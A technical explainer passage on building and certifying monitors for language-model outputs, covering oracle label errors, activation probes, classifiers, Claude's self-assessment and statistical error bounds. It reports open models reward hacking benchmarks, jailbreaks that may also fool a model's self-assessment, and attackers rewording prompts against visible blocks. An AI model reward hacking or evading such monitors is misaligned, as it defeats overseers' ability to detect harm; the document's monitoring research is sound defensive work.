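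Shao and colleagues later automated the labeling. Their model wrote several independent criticisms of each new proof, then repeated meta-verification checks determined by majority vote whether the reported errors were real. If enough of the criticisms that gave the lowest score passed, the proof received that score. If none of the criticisms found a real error, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones.

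The automatic labels reportedly agreed well with expert judgments. But if none of the criticisms identifies the error in a flawed proof, the proof still gets a perfect score, and the next version of the model learns from that label.

It is also unclear how much a meta-verifier helps in other settings. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier and found that it had little effect. Their models were smaller, and they measured whether the criticisms helped another model correct its solutions.

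They had more success with a different source of labels. They showed a model the reference solution, which makes errors much easier to find, and trained a copy of the model to give the same criticisms without seeing the solution. After up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision, the share of hard problems solved was 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with an untrained one. Developers can use this method only where reference solutions exist.

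### How often graders disagree

Experts agree most often on simple questions, such as whether a proof is correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked over 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Exact agreement is much lower on finer scales. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

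How often graders agree depends on the question they are asked as well as the scale. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some second graders marked a solution wrong because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed.

Graders can also agree less on one set of answers than on another. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, two experts' grades had a kappa of 0.77 on one set and 0.48 on another. The paper attributes such disagreement partly to different views on partial credit.

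AI labelers have similar difficulties. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a reasoning model to label the steps of a system that searches for information and answers questions. The labeler's agreement with a more advanced model, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where it had to judge whether a step added something new and useful. Developers should therefore ask labelers only for the judgments their guarantee depends on. If the guarantee concerns whether references exist, labelers don't have to rate the quality of the sources.

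Agreement between judges gives only a rough idea of how often they are wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that each judge errs independently with probability p. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%. But most of the disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If judges make only this kind of mistake, and about 57% of the proofs are faulty, then 0.57 × 2q(1 − q) = 0.096, where q is the share of faulty proofs that a judge wrongly accepts, so q ≈ 9%. The true figure is higher still if judges tend to overlook the same subtle errors, because they then agree on the wrong verdict.

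*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had two experts grade more than 40% of the solutions and discuss those on which they differed by more than one point. ProcessBench instead discarded 30% of its solutions because of low agreement, according to Kamoi and colleagues. Discarding disputed items gives cleaner labels but probably leaves an easier set, on which a monitor will look better than it is. Neither method finds items on which all the graders are wrong.

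### What label errors do to the monitor

Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found both random-looking and systematic errors in the grading of student proofs. Human teaching assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed a mistake. A language model often found the mistakes but consistently graded them more harshly, for example when a student skipped steps the course allowed them to skip.

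Suppose a share p of some group of similar items is truly bad, and the oracle gives the wrong label to a random share η of all items. The share of the group labeled bad is then

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

As long as η is below one half, groups with more bad items still get more bad labels. With enough data, a monitor can learn to rank the groups correctly, although its scores will no longer be accurate probabilities. The differences between groups shrink to 1 − 2η times their true size, so the monitor needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

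Systematic errors don't average out as more labels are collected. If the oracle accepts every fabricated reference that has a real author's name, more labels only make the monitor more confident in accepting such references. Many errors in practice are partly systematic. For example, judges may overlook subtle mistakes more often than obvious ones, so a monitor trained on their labels learns to accept subtle mistakes too.

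Label errors also distort the measured miss rate, even if they don't affect training. The table shows the miss rate the invented service would measure if its oracle labeled a full day's answers. The monitor's true miss rate is 30% in every row.

| The oracle's errors | Answers labeled bad | Of these, passed by the monitor | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% |
| Accepts a random 20% of bad answers | 16,000 | 4,800 | 30% |
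| Accepts 4,000 bad answers that the monitor also passes | 16,000 | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| Rejects a random 1% of good answers | 29,800 | 15,760 | 53% |

Rejecting 1% of good answers has a large effect because the monitor correctly passes 9,760 of the 9,800 answers wrongly labeled bad, and these then count as misses. Experts could fix this fairly easily by rechecking the apparent misses in a random sample. A sample of 15,000 answers would contain about 236 apparent misses. The experts would find that about 146 of these were good answers, and the estimate would fall back to about 30%.

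Bad answers that both the oracle and the monitor accept are much harder to find. In the table's third row, they make up 4,000 of the 980,000 answers that both accept, so experts would have to check about 245 answers to find one. Developers can instead plant known errors and see how many the oracle catches, as Obeso and colleagues did, but this only tests for the kinds of error they think to plant.

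## Choosing and training the monitor

A monitor can be a single formula applied to a language model's activations, a small model that reads text, or the monitored model itself. They differ in how much computation they need and how much they can detect about an answer.

The table gives rough estimates of the compute needed to monitor a language model with 70 billion parameters. Most rows are based on the assumption that a model does two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes.

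| Monitor | What it reads | Extra computation, relative to writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The model's activations at one layer | About 0.00001% |
| Text classifier or cross-encoder with 400 million parameters | The answer, or the request and the answer together | About 0.6% |
| The monitored model, asked for a short verdict | The conversation it has just processed | Under 2% in one deployment |
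| Model with 4 billion parameters that writes as much reasoning as it reads | The text | About 11% |

A probe adds this little compute only for developers who run the monitored model themselves. A company that buys answers through another company's interface can't see the activations, so it has to use a monitor that reads text, or run an open model over each answer and attach a probe to that model.

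### What the monitor cannot see

Some disagreement with the oracle comes from missing information, and better training can't remove it. Let z be what the monitor can see of an item, and let η(z) be the probability that the oracle objects to an item that looks like z. The monitor has to treat all these items alike. If it flags them, it disagrees with the oracle on a share 1 − η(z) of them, and if it passes them, on a share η(z). The better choice gives the smaller of the two, so

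Pr[M(x) ≠ O(x)] ≥ E[min(η(z), 1 − η(z))]

where E is the average over all items.

In the invented service, suppose the monitor can only sort answers into two groups: 18,000 suspicious answers, of which 14,000 are bad, and 982,000 ordinary-looking answers, of which 6,000 are bad. It makes the fewest errors by flagging the first group and passing the second, which gives 10,000 errors, or 1% of all answers. The service's monitor already does this. It could catch more bad answers by also flagging some of the second group, but it would raise about 163 false alarms for each additional bad answer it caught.

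Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any item with η(z) above 10%, even though this increases its total disagreement with the oracle.

The service's oracle can search the web, but its monitor has only what its model learned in training. To the monitor, a reference to an obscure article, or to one published after training, can look just like a convincing fake. A monitor with a complete list of articles could tell from the text of a reference whether the article exists, so developers can reduce this problem by using a model that knows more or by giving the monitor a source it can check.

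### Probes on activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For Llama-3.3-70B, training fits about 8,200 numbers. Obeso and colleagues placed their probes 95% of the way through the model's layers.

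For training data, the researchers asked language models for long, detailed answers about technical subjects, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude then searched the web and labeled each name, date or citation as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers treated the last two labels as fabricated, so they also counted genuine details that the search couldn't confirm. This may help explain why the labeler wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details in the test with planted errors.

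The usual training loss for a yes-or-no label is binary cross-entropy:

BCE(y, p) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The label y is 1 for a bad item and 0 for a good one. The loss is small when the score p is close to the label and very large when p is close to the opposite label. Across many items that look alike, the average loss is lowest when p equals the fraction of them that the oracle rejected, so training pushes the score toward η(z).

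A label for a whole detail doesn't fit every token in it. If the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, only the last digits may be mistaken. The researchers therefore combined two terms:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ for i in s)

The first sum covers every token. Tokens inside a labeled detail have a weight aᵢ of 10 and all others have a weight of 1, because most tokens lie outside any detail and would otherwise dominate. The second sum uses only the highest-scoring token in each labeled detail s, so a fabricated detail needs just one high-scoring token, while all the tokens in a genuine detail must score low. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the first term gives the probe a steady signal early on and the second then lets it concentrate on the most informative tokens.

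The more accurate version adds adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the language model's layers. These can also change what the model writes. To limit this, the researchers penalized changes to the model's next-token probabilities. With a moderate penalty, the monitor for Llama-3.1-8B was nearly as accurate as with no penalty. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, preferred the answers of the model altered with this penalty to the original's 52.8% of the time.

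The researchers compared methods by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random bad item gets a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One of the methods they compared was semantic entropy, in which a model answers several times and a program measures how much the meanings differ. This takes far more computation than a probe. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

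| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (no training data) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics solutions (no training data) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The result on mathematics is surprising because these solutions contain few names or dates to fabricate. The probes may be detecting a more general sign that the model is likely to be wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, though, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on mathematics (0.85 against 0.845).

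The length of the training answers mattered more than their topic. When tested on short trivia answers, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUC of the best probes. Probes trained only on short answers, which are much easier to label, fell about 0.10 behind on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap.

Probes also worked on text from other models. When the researchers ran one model over another's answers, the probe's AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on labeled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own. A developer may therefore not need to run the oracle again for every new model.

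Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on answers written by larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models state facts that a smaller model hasn't learned and so can't confirm. The information limit predicts this, although the larger models' probes also had more trainable weights, which may explain part of their advantage.

Checking one detail at a time can also miss errors. An answer can connect a real person to a real event they had nothing to do with, without fabricating any name or date. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production use.

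*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the company Goodfire, uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut such as copying an answer key. By Goodfire's own count, three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts on three common benchmarks. Goodfire uses the term broadly, and its examples include reproducing a solution from memory when the instructions were to work it out.

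Goodfire's researchers took simple, artificial code examples, averaged the activations separately for those with and without hacking, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights w. To see what the probe responds to, they looked for the web texts with the highest scores. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image.

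Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning. This is plausible, because a model's text can omit its reason for an action while its activations still carry traces of it. But a high share of correct flags would not be impressive when half or more of all attempts involve hacking, because a monitor that flags everything would then be right at least half the time.

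### Why a high AUC is not a guarantee

Two monitors with the same AUC can catch very different numbers of bad answers at the same false-alarm limit. Suppose one monitor for the invented service scores 80% of the bad answers above every good answer and ranks the other 20% randomly among the good ones. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A second monitor scores every bad answer above 90% of the good ones but below the remaining 10%, so its AUC is also 0.90. If the service can tolerate 4,000 false alarms a day, the first monitor catches about 16,000 bad answers. The second catches none, because it would have to flag 98,000 good answers before it reached a bad one.

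The monitor with the higher AUC can be the worse choice. On the mathematics solutions from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe with adapters had a slightly higher AUC than the linear probe. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct solutions, it caught 65% of the wrong ones, while the linear probe caught 69%.

Similarly, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear formula with a small neural network trained on labels from the same dataset. The AUC on long answers rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of fabrications caught at a 10% false alarm rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. The AUC figures may be unreliable, since for each probe the paper lists the same number for AUC and accuracy, which are different measures.

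AUC also does not change with the base rate, so it can't show what fraction of flags will be correct. Developers can use it to choose between designs early on, but a guarantee requires a specific threshold and a bound on the errors at that threshold.

### Text classifiers and cross-encoders

A text classifier is a small language model that outputs a score instead of more text. It can check answers from any source, because it doesn't need activations from the model that wrote them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared small classifiers with probes on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The probes were about as robust and used negligible compute, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The two kinds of monitor therefore seem to make partly different mistakes, so developers with enough compute can benefit from using both.

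A classifier often needs to see the request as well as the answer. Instructions for handling a chemical, for example, can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked for. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that read both sides of the conversation. In tests with human attackers, it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it increased computation by 50%. The 0.6% in the table above is therefore only realistic for very small classifiers.

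A cross-encoder is a classifier that reads the request and the answer in a single pass, so it can relate each word of one to each word of the other. The distilled version of Weaver, described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, is a cross-encoder with about 400 million parameters. Its oracle is a combination of 33 judges and reward models (models trained to score answers), most with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

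These 33 verifiers vary in quality, so Weaver gives more weight to the accurate ones. It has correct labels for only 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate what share of answers is correct. It then works out each verifier's accuracy from how often pairs of verifiers agree. If two verifiers err independently, their rate of agreement depends only on their accuracies and on the share of correct answers, so the agreement rates for all the pairs give a set of equations to solve. Weaver then combines the votes with Bayes' rule:

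Pr[correct, given the votes] ∝ Pr[correct] × Πₖ Pr[vote k, given correct]

An accurate verifier's vote changes the result more than a poor one's. But verifiers don't err independently. The researchers found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. When verifiers make the same mistakes, the formula overstates the evidence from their agreement.

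The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and used Weaver to choose one answer. On average across four benchmarks, the chosen answer was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the most common answer. They then trained the cross-encoder to predict Weaver's probabilities. Probabilities contain more information for training the monitor than yes-or-no verdicts, because they show which answers the 33 verifiers left in doubt.

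The distilled model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy according to the paper's abstract, and 98.2% according to a later section. Both figures understate the loss, because many answers are correct without any selection. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama's first answer was right 78.0% of the time. Selecting answers with Weaver raised this to 93.4%, and selecting them with the distilled model raised it to 91.4%, so the distilled model kept about 87% of the improvement.

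It also needed many labels. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy depended heavily on how much of the dataset the researchers used for training:

| Share of the dataset used for training | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 42.6% |
| 20% | 52.7% |
| 50% | 63.1% |
| 80% | 71.8% |
| Full Weaver, for comparison | 73.2% |

Llama's first answer was right 42.9% of the time, so with 5% of the data the distilled model did not help. Even the best result comes from training and testing on parts of the same benchmark.

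The paper's totals for computation don't seem to match its reported saving of 99.97%. Processing one question's 100 answers takes 35.35 exaFLOPs with the full system and 1.01 with the distilled one, a saving of 97%. (An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.) The figures are roughly consistent if both totals include about 1 exaFLOP for writing the answers. Distillation would then remove nearly all the computation used for checking, and most of what remained would go to writing the answers.

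### Small models that reason before the verdict

A small model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) trained models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters to imitate the written checks of GPT-4o mini, a larger model. The small model wrote eight separate checks of each solution to a mathematics problem, and the researchers averaged the eight verdicts.

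The trained monitors still made many errors. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 38% of the solutions that the monitor accepted were wrong, and it rejected 22% of the correct ones. Arithmetic was one weakness. In a separate test, the researchers tried an untrained copy of this model on calculations with 3 to 10 three-digit numbers. Half of the calculations had slightly wrong answers, and the model's verdicts became less accurate as the calculations got longer.

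Having the model write a short program to do the calculation solved most of this problem. The researchers then added the same step to the trained monitor, which discarded any solution that failed its program's check. This cut the share of accepted solutions that were wrong from 38% to 23%, but the share of correct solutions rejected rose from 22% to 26%, mostly because some of the programs were wrong. When choosing among 64 solutions, the 1-billion-parameter monitor with this step did better than an 8-billion-parameter monitor without it.

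For factual questions, the tool was a Wikipedia search that returned three documents, and the small model checked the solution's claims against them. This improved the choice of answers overall, but the benefit was unstable because the documents varied in quality. The improvement was much larger when GPT-4o wrote a suitable document for each question. A monitor with search is therefore limited by what the search finds, just as a search-based oracle is.

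Kang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for tools. There are about 2M³ statements of the form a + b = c when a and b are below M. They argue that a near-perfect monitor without a tool has to store information in proportion to M³, while a monitor with a calculator has to store none. This treats every sum as a separate fact to memorize, but a model could instead learn the short rule for addition that covers every case. The argument applies better to checking references, because no rule generates the list of existing articles.

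For the invented service, giving the monitor a local list of article titles might therefore help more than making it larger. The monitor could then recognize many obscure but genuine references without the cost of a web search. References missing from the list would still be uncertain.

### Asking the monitored model

The monitored model can judge its own conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this to detect harmful use of Claude. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and Claude states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

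A separate model would have to read the conversation from the beginning, but Claude has already processed it and the system keeps the intermediate results in memory, so Claude only has to process the assessment instruction and write a few tokens. These assessments added less than 2% to the computation in live traffic, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

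The oracle is a stronger classifier, a model with detailed instructions on what to flag. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5's self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations this classifier flags and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, also measured against the classifier.

According to 凤凰网, training had two stages. First, Claude learned to imitate assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read all the safety rules. The loss covered only the assessment, not the conversation before it, so that Claude would not learn to produce the harmful material in the examples. Then reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, reaching the right verdict, naming the right type of harm, recognizing refusals and giving a priority close to the teacher's.

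At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the smallest of the four models tested caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. Removing all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data hardly reduced detection of those harms. A large model can probably already recognize fraud, so training mainly has to teach it to flag what it recognizes.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model is not an independent check on itself. A prompt that persuades Claude to help with something harmful may also persuade it that the conversation was fine, whereas a separate classifier has not been through the same persuasion. However, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that language models often answer questions they themselves flag as harmful, so a model that has complied with a request may still report it.

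The objection matters most when attackers can see the verdicts. When Anthropic tested self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered a block and try other wordings. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background, where users can't see them.

The company also groups the flags by customer every day, which helps when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false alarms, so only 7% of the flags would be correct. But false alarms tend to be spread over many customers, while someone who repeatedly misuses the model collects many flags in a day. In one case, the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

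## Measuring the monitor's error and putting a bound on it

After training a monitor, developers run it on the random calibration set they put aside earlier and count how often it disagrees with the oracle. They use that count to compute an upper bound on its error rate over the whole stream, at a confidence level they choose in advance. The bound applies to the distribution the sample came from. It doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so it is as valid for a probe as for a large reasoning model.

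### Exact limits from a sample

Suppose the calibration set contains n items that the oracle rejected, and the monitor passes k of them. The observed miss rate is k/n, but the true rate could be higher if the sample was a lucky one. If the true miss rate is β, the probability of seeing k or fewer misses is

Pr[k or fewer misses] = Σᵢ C(n, i) βⁱ (1 − β)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of β that makes this probability 5%. Statisticians call this limit exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves instead of approximating them with a bell curve. For an interval with both a lower and an upper limit, they allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

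A random sample of 15,000 answers from the invented service contains about 300 bad ones, and the monitor passes about 90 of them. The upper limit on its miss rate is 34.7%, just below the 35% in the service's guarantee. The false-alarm rate is easier to bound because the same sample contains about 14,700 good answers. The monitor flags about 60 of them, so the upper limit is 0.51%, close to the true rate of 0.41%.

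If the monitor misses none of the n bad items, the formula reduces to (1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to β = 3/n. The miss rate is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*.

### The cost of certifying rare misses

By the rule of three, showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of bad answers takes about 300 bad answers with no misses. For the invented service, that means about 15,000 random labels, or $1,500. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes ten times as many labels and costs $15,000. The cost also rises as the service gives fewer bad answers. If only 0.2% of its answers were bad, showing a miss rate below 1% would cost $15,000.

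Developers can allow for a few misses by collecting more labels:

| Misses allowed | Bad answers needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | $1,500 |
| 1 | 473 | $2,400 |
| 2 | 628 | $3,100 |
| 3 | 773 | $3,900 |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for no misses, find one, and then extend the sample to 473 bad answers, they have given the monitor two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

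A test that allows some misses is often worth the money, because a good monitor can easily fail one that allows none. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% catches all 299 bad answers only 22% of the time. Even one with a miss rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time.

Labeling only the answers that the monitor passed still takes many labels. A 1% miss rate would leave 200 bad answers among about 980,000 passed ones, or 0.02%. To show that the share is below 0.02%, the service again needs about 15,000 labels with no bad answer among them.

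The oracle also has to be extremely accurate for such a test. If it wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000, a sample of 15,000 will contain one or two good answers labeled bad. If the monitor correctly passes one of them, that counts as a miss and the monitor fails the test.

### Searching for a threshold

The calculations so far assume that developers test a single monitor, with a threshold they fixed before looking at the calibration set. Suppose they instead test 20 monitors, each with a true miss rate just above 1%. Each has almost a 5% chance of showing no misses among 299 bad answers. If the monitors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Trying 20 neighboring thresholds on one monitor is less risky because they share most of their errors, but the stated 95% confidence is still not adjusted for the search.

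Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method that does. It has five steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration set.
2. For each one, assume that its error rate is above the tolerated limit.
3. Calculate a p-value, which limits the probability of a calibration result at least this good if that assumption were true. For yes-or-no errors, the binomial formula above gives it, with β set to the limit.
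4. Approve the thresholds with small enough p-values, using a rule that keeps the chance of even one wrong approval below 5%.
5. Use any approved threshold, such as the one with the fewest false alarms.

The simplest rule for the fourth step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 100 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.05%. The monitor would then have to catch all of 757 bad answers instead of all of 299, which would cost the service about $3,800.

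Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. Developers test thresholds one at a time, each at the full 5% level, starting with the one most likely to pass and stopping at the first failure. For misses, they would start with a very low threshold, which flags almost everything, and gradually raise it. A wrong approval can happen only if the first threshold with too high a miss rate passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order can't depend on the calibration data.

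A careful search needs no extra correction when developers limit the miss rate of a single monitor. The correction matters more when they compare different monitors or limit a rate that can move in either direction, such as the share of flags that are wrong, which may rise or fall as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method handles such rates and can limit several at once, such as misses and false alarms. Sometimes no threshold passes, and the developers then need a better monitor, more labels or a looser limit.

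The choice of test also makes a large difference. A common one uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, where δ is the tolerated chance of being wrong. This margin doesn't shrink when errors are rare, so even with no misses, it takes about 15,000 bad answers to show a miss rate below 1%, compared with 299 for the exact test. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared three tests for setting the confidence threshold at which a model answers instead of abstaining, using 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. At strict error limits, a threshold passed the Hoeffding test for 51 combinations, a test that also uses the observed variance for 72, and a third that treats the data as a series of bets for 80. Most combinations failed all three tests, largely because the models made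 far more errors than the limits allowed.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that needs fewer labels but offers a weaker guarantee. To limit the miss rate to α, developers run the monitor on n bad calibration items and count the misses k at each threshold. They then choose the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

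The added 1 in the numerator treats the next bad item as a miss, whatever its score.

With 299 bad answers and a limit of 1%, the rule allows two misses, so the threshold is the third-lowest of their scores. If the next bad answer is *exchangeable* with these 299, meaning that every ordering of the 300 answers is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is among the lowest three, which has probability 3/300, or 1%.

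Independent random draws from the same stream are exchangeable, but a set of answers may not be if many come from one conversation or if the set spans a change in the inputs. Developers can reduce the first problem by sampling conversations and keeping each one entirely inside or outside the calibration set.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, as well as over the answers. With any particular set, the true miss rate may be higher:

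| Method | Bad answers labeled | Misses allowed | Chance that the true miss rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limit at 95% confidence | 299 | 0 | 5% |
| Conformal risk control | 299 | 2 | 42% |
| Conformal risk control, smallest possible sample | 99 | 0 | 37% |

These figures are for developers who choose the highest threshold each method permits. The last row would cost the service only about $500.

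An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the same spread. They calibrated an image model to miss, on average, at most 10% of the polyp pixels in pictures of the gut, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% on many of the splits. An average guarantee may suit operators who recalibrate a service every week and care about its total misses over a year, but a system released once, with one calibration set, needs the stricter kind.

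Conformal risk control also requires that raising the threshold can only add errors. This is true of misses, but not of the share of flags that are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to cases where the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that one more calibration item would hardly change the result.

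Developers also have to check the denominator of the rate they are limiting. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which actions an AI agent may carry out on a phone. Its formula divides the number of harmful actions carried out by the number of actions the agent proposes, although the paper describes a 1% limit as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the agent carried out only half of its proposals, a 1% limit would allow up to 2% of the actions it took to be harmful. The invented service's monitor misses 30% of bad answers but would already meet a 1% limit of this kind, because the bad answers it passes make up 0.6% of all answers.

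Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both average and high-confidence limits on the error rate of a monitor that scores mathematics solutions step by step and raises an alarm at the first step that looks bad enough. They calibrated on whole solutions, which matters because a monitor that flags 1% of good steps at random would flag about 18% of good solutions with 20 steps. When they calibrated on only the incorrect solutions to limit misses, the miss rate stayed within the chosen limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms.

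A valid limit on one kind of error therefore doesn't make a weak monitor useful. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the monitor's score with one that needs no extra model: the probability that the model writing the solution gave to its least likely token in each step. With false alarms limited to around 30%, the trained monitor caught over 90% of the incorrect solutions by Mistral 7B, an older small model, while the token probability score caught about half.

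### Limits for particular kinds of input

Even a limit that holds with 95% confidence only bounds the average error over inputs. Suppose 5% of the service's bad answers are in Finnish, and the monitor misses 20% of those and none of the others. Its overall miss rate is 1%, so it can pass a test that allows slightly more than 1%, even though Finnish users get much worse service than everyone else.

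Developers can set a separate threshold and permitted error rate for each kind of input. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for tool calls, the instructions through which a language model operates other software. It divides the fields of a call by purpose and gives each purpose its own threshold and permitted error rate. Purposes that can't be certified individually go into a high-risk group with a shared threshold.

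Each additional group needs its own labels. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of ten languages, the service needs about 300 bad answers per language, which costs about $15,000 in total. This assumes that the service can recognize the language before calling the oracle and that 2% of the answers in each language are bad. If all ten limits must hold together with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 528 bad answers per language and the total cost to about $26,000. Developers therefore have to choose a few groups where they expect the monitor to do worse or where a miss would do the most harm.

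### Correcting the monitor's estimate of the overall rate

A service that only wants to know what share of its answers is bad needs far fewer labels. It could label a random sample with the oracle and ignore the monitor, or it could count the monitor's flags and ignore the oracle. The first estimate is imprecise and the second is biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), combines the two:

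estimate = (share of all answers that the monitor flags) − (average of M(x) − O(x) in the sample)

As before, M(x) and O(x) are the verdicts of the monitor and the oracle, 1 for bad and 0 for good. The second term measures the error in the monitor's count, and subtracting it removes the bias.

In the invented service, the monitor flags 1.8% of a day's answers. The service checks a random 2,000 of that day's answers with the oracle, for $200, and finds that the monitor missed 12 bad answers and raised 8 false alarms. In this sample, the monitor undercounts bad answers by (12 − 8)/2,000, or 0.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the bad-answer rate is 1.8% + 0.2%, or 2.0%.

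The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(variance of M(x) − O(x) / n + variance of M(x) / N)

where n is the 2,000 double-checked answers and N is the million that the monitor scored. The two verdicts differ on 1% of the sample, so the first variance is about 0.01. With N this large, the second term hardly matters. The result is 0.22 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. With the oracle labels alone, the standard error would be √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or 0.31 points. To reach 0.22 without the monitor, the service would need about 3,900 labels.

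The uncorrected count would give a much narrower interval, from about 1.77% to 1.83%, because its standard error is only 0.013 percentage points, but that interval would exclude the true rate.

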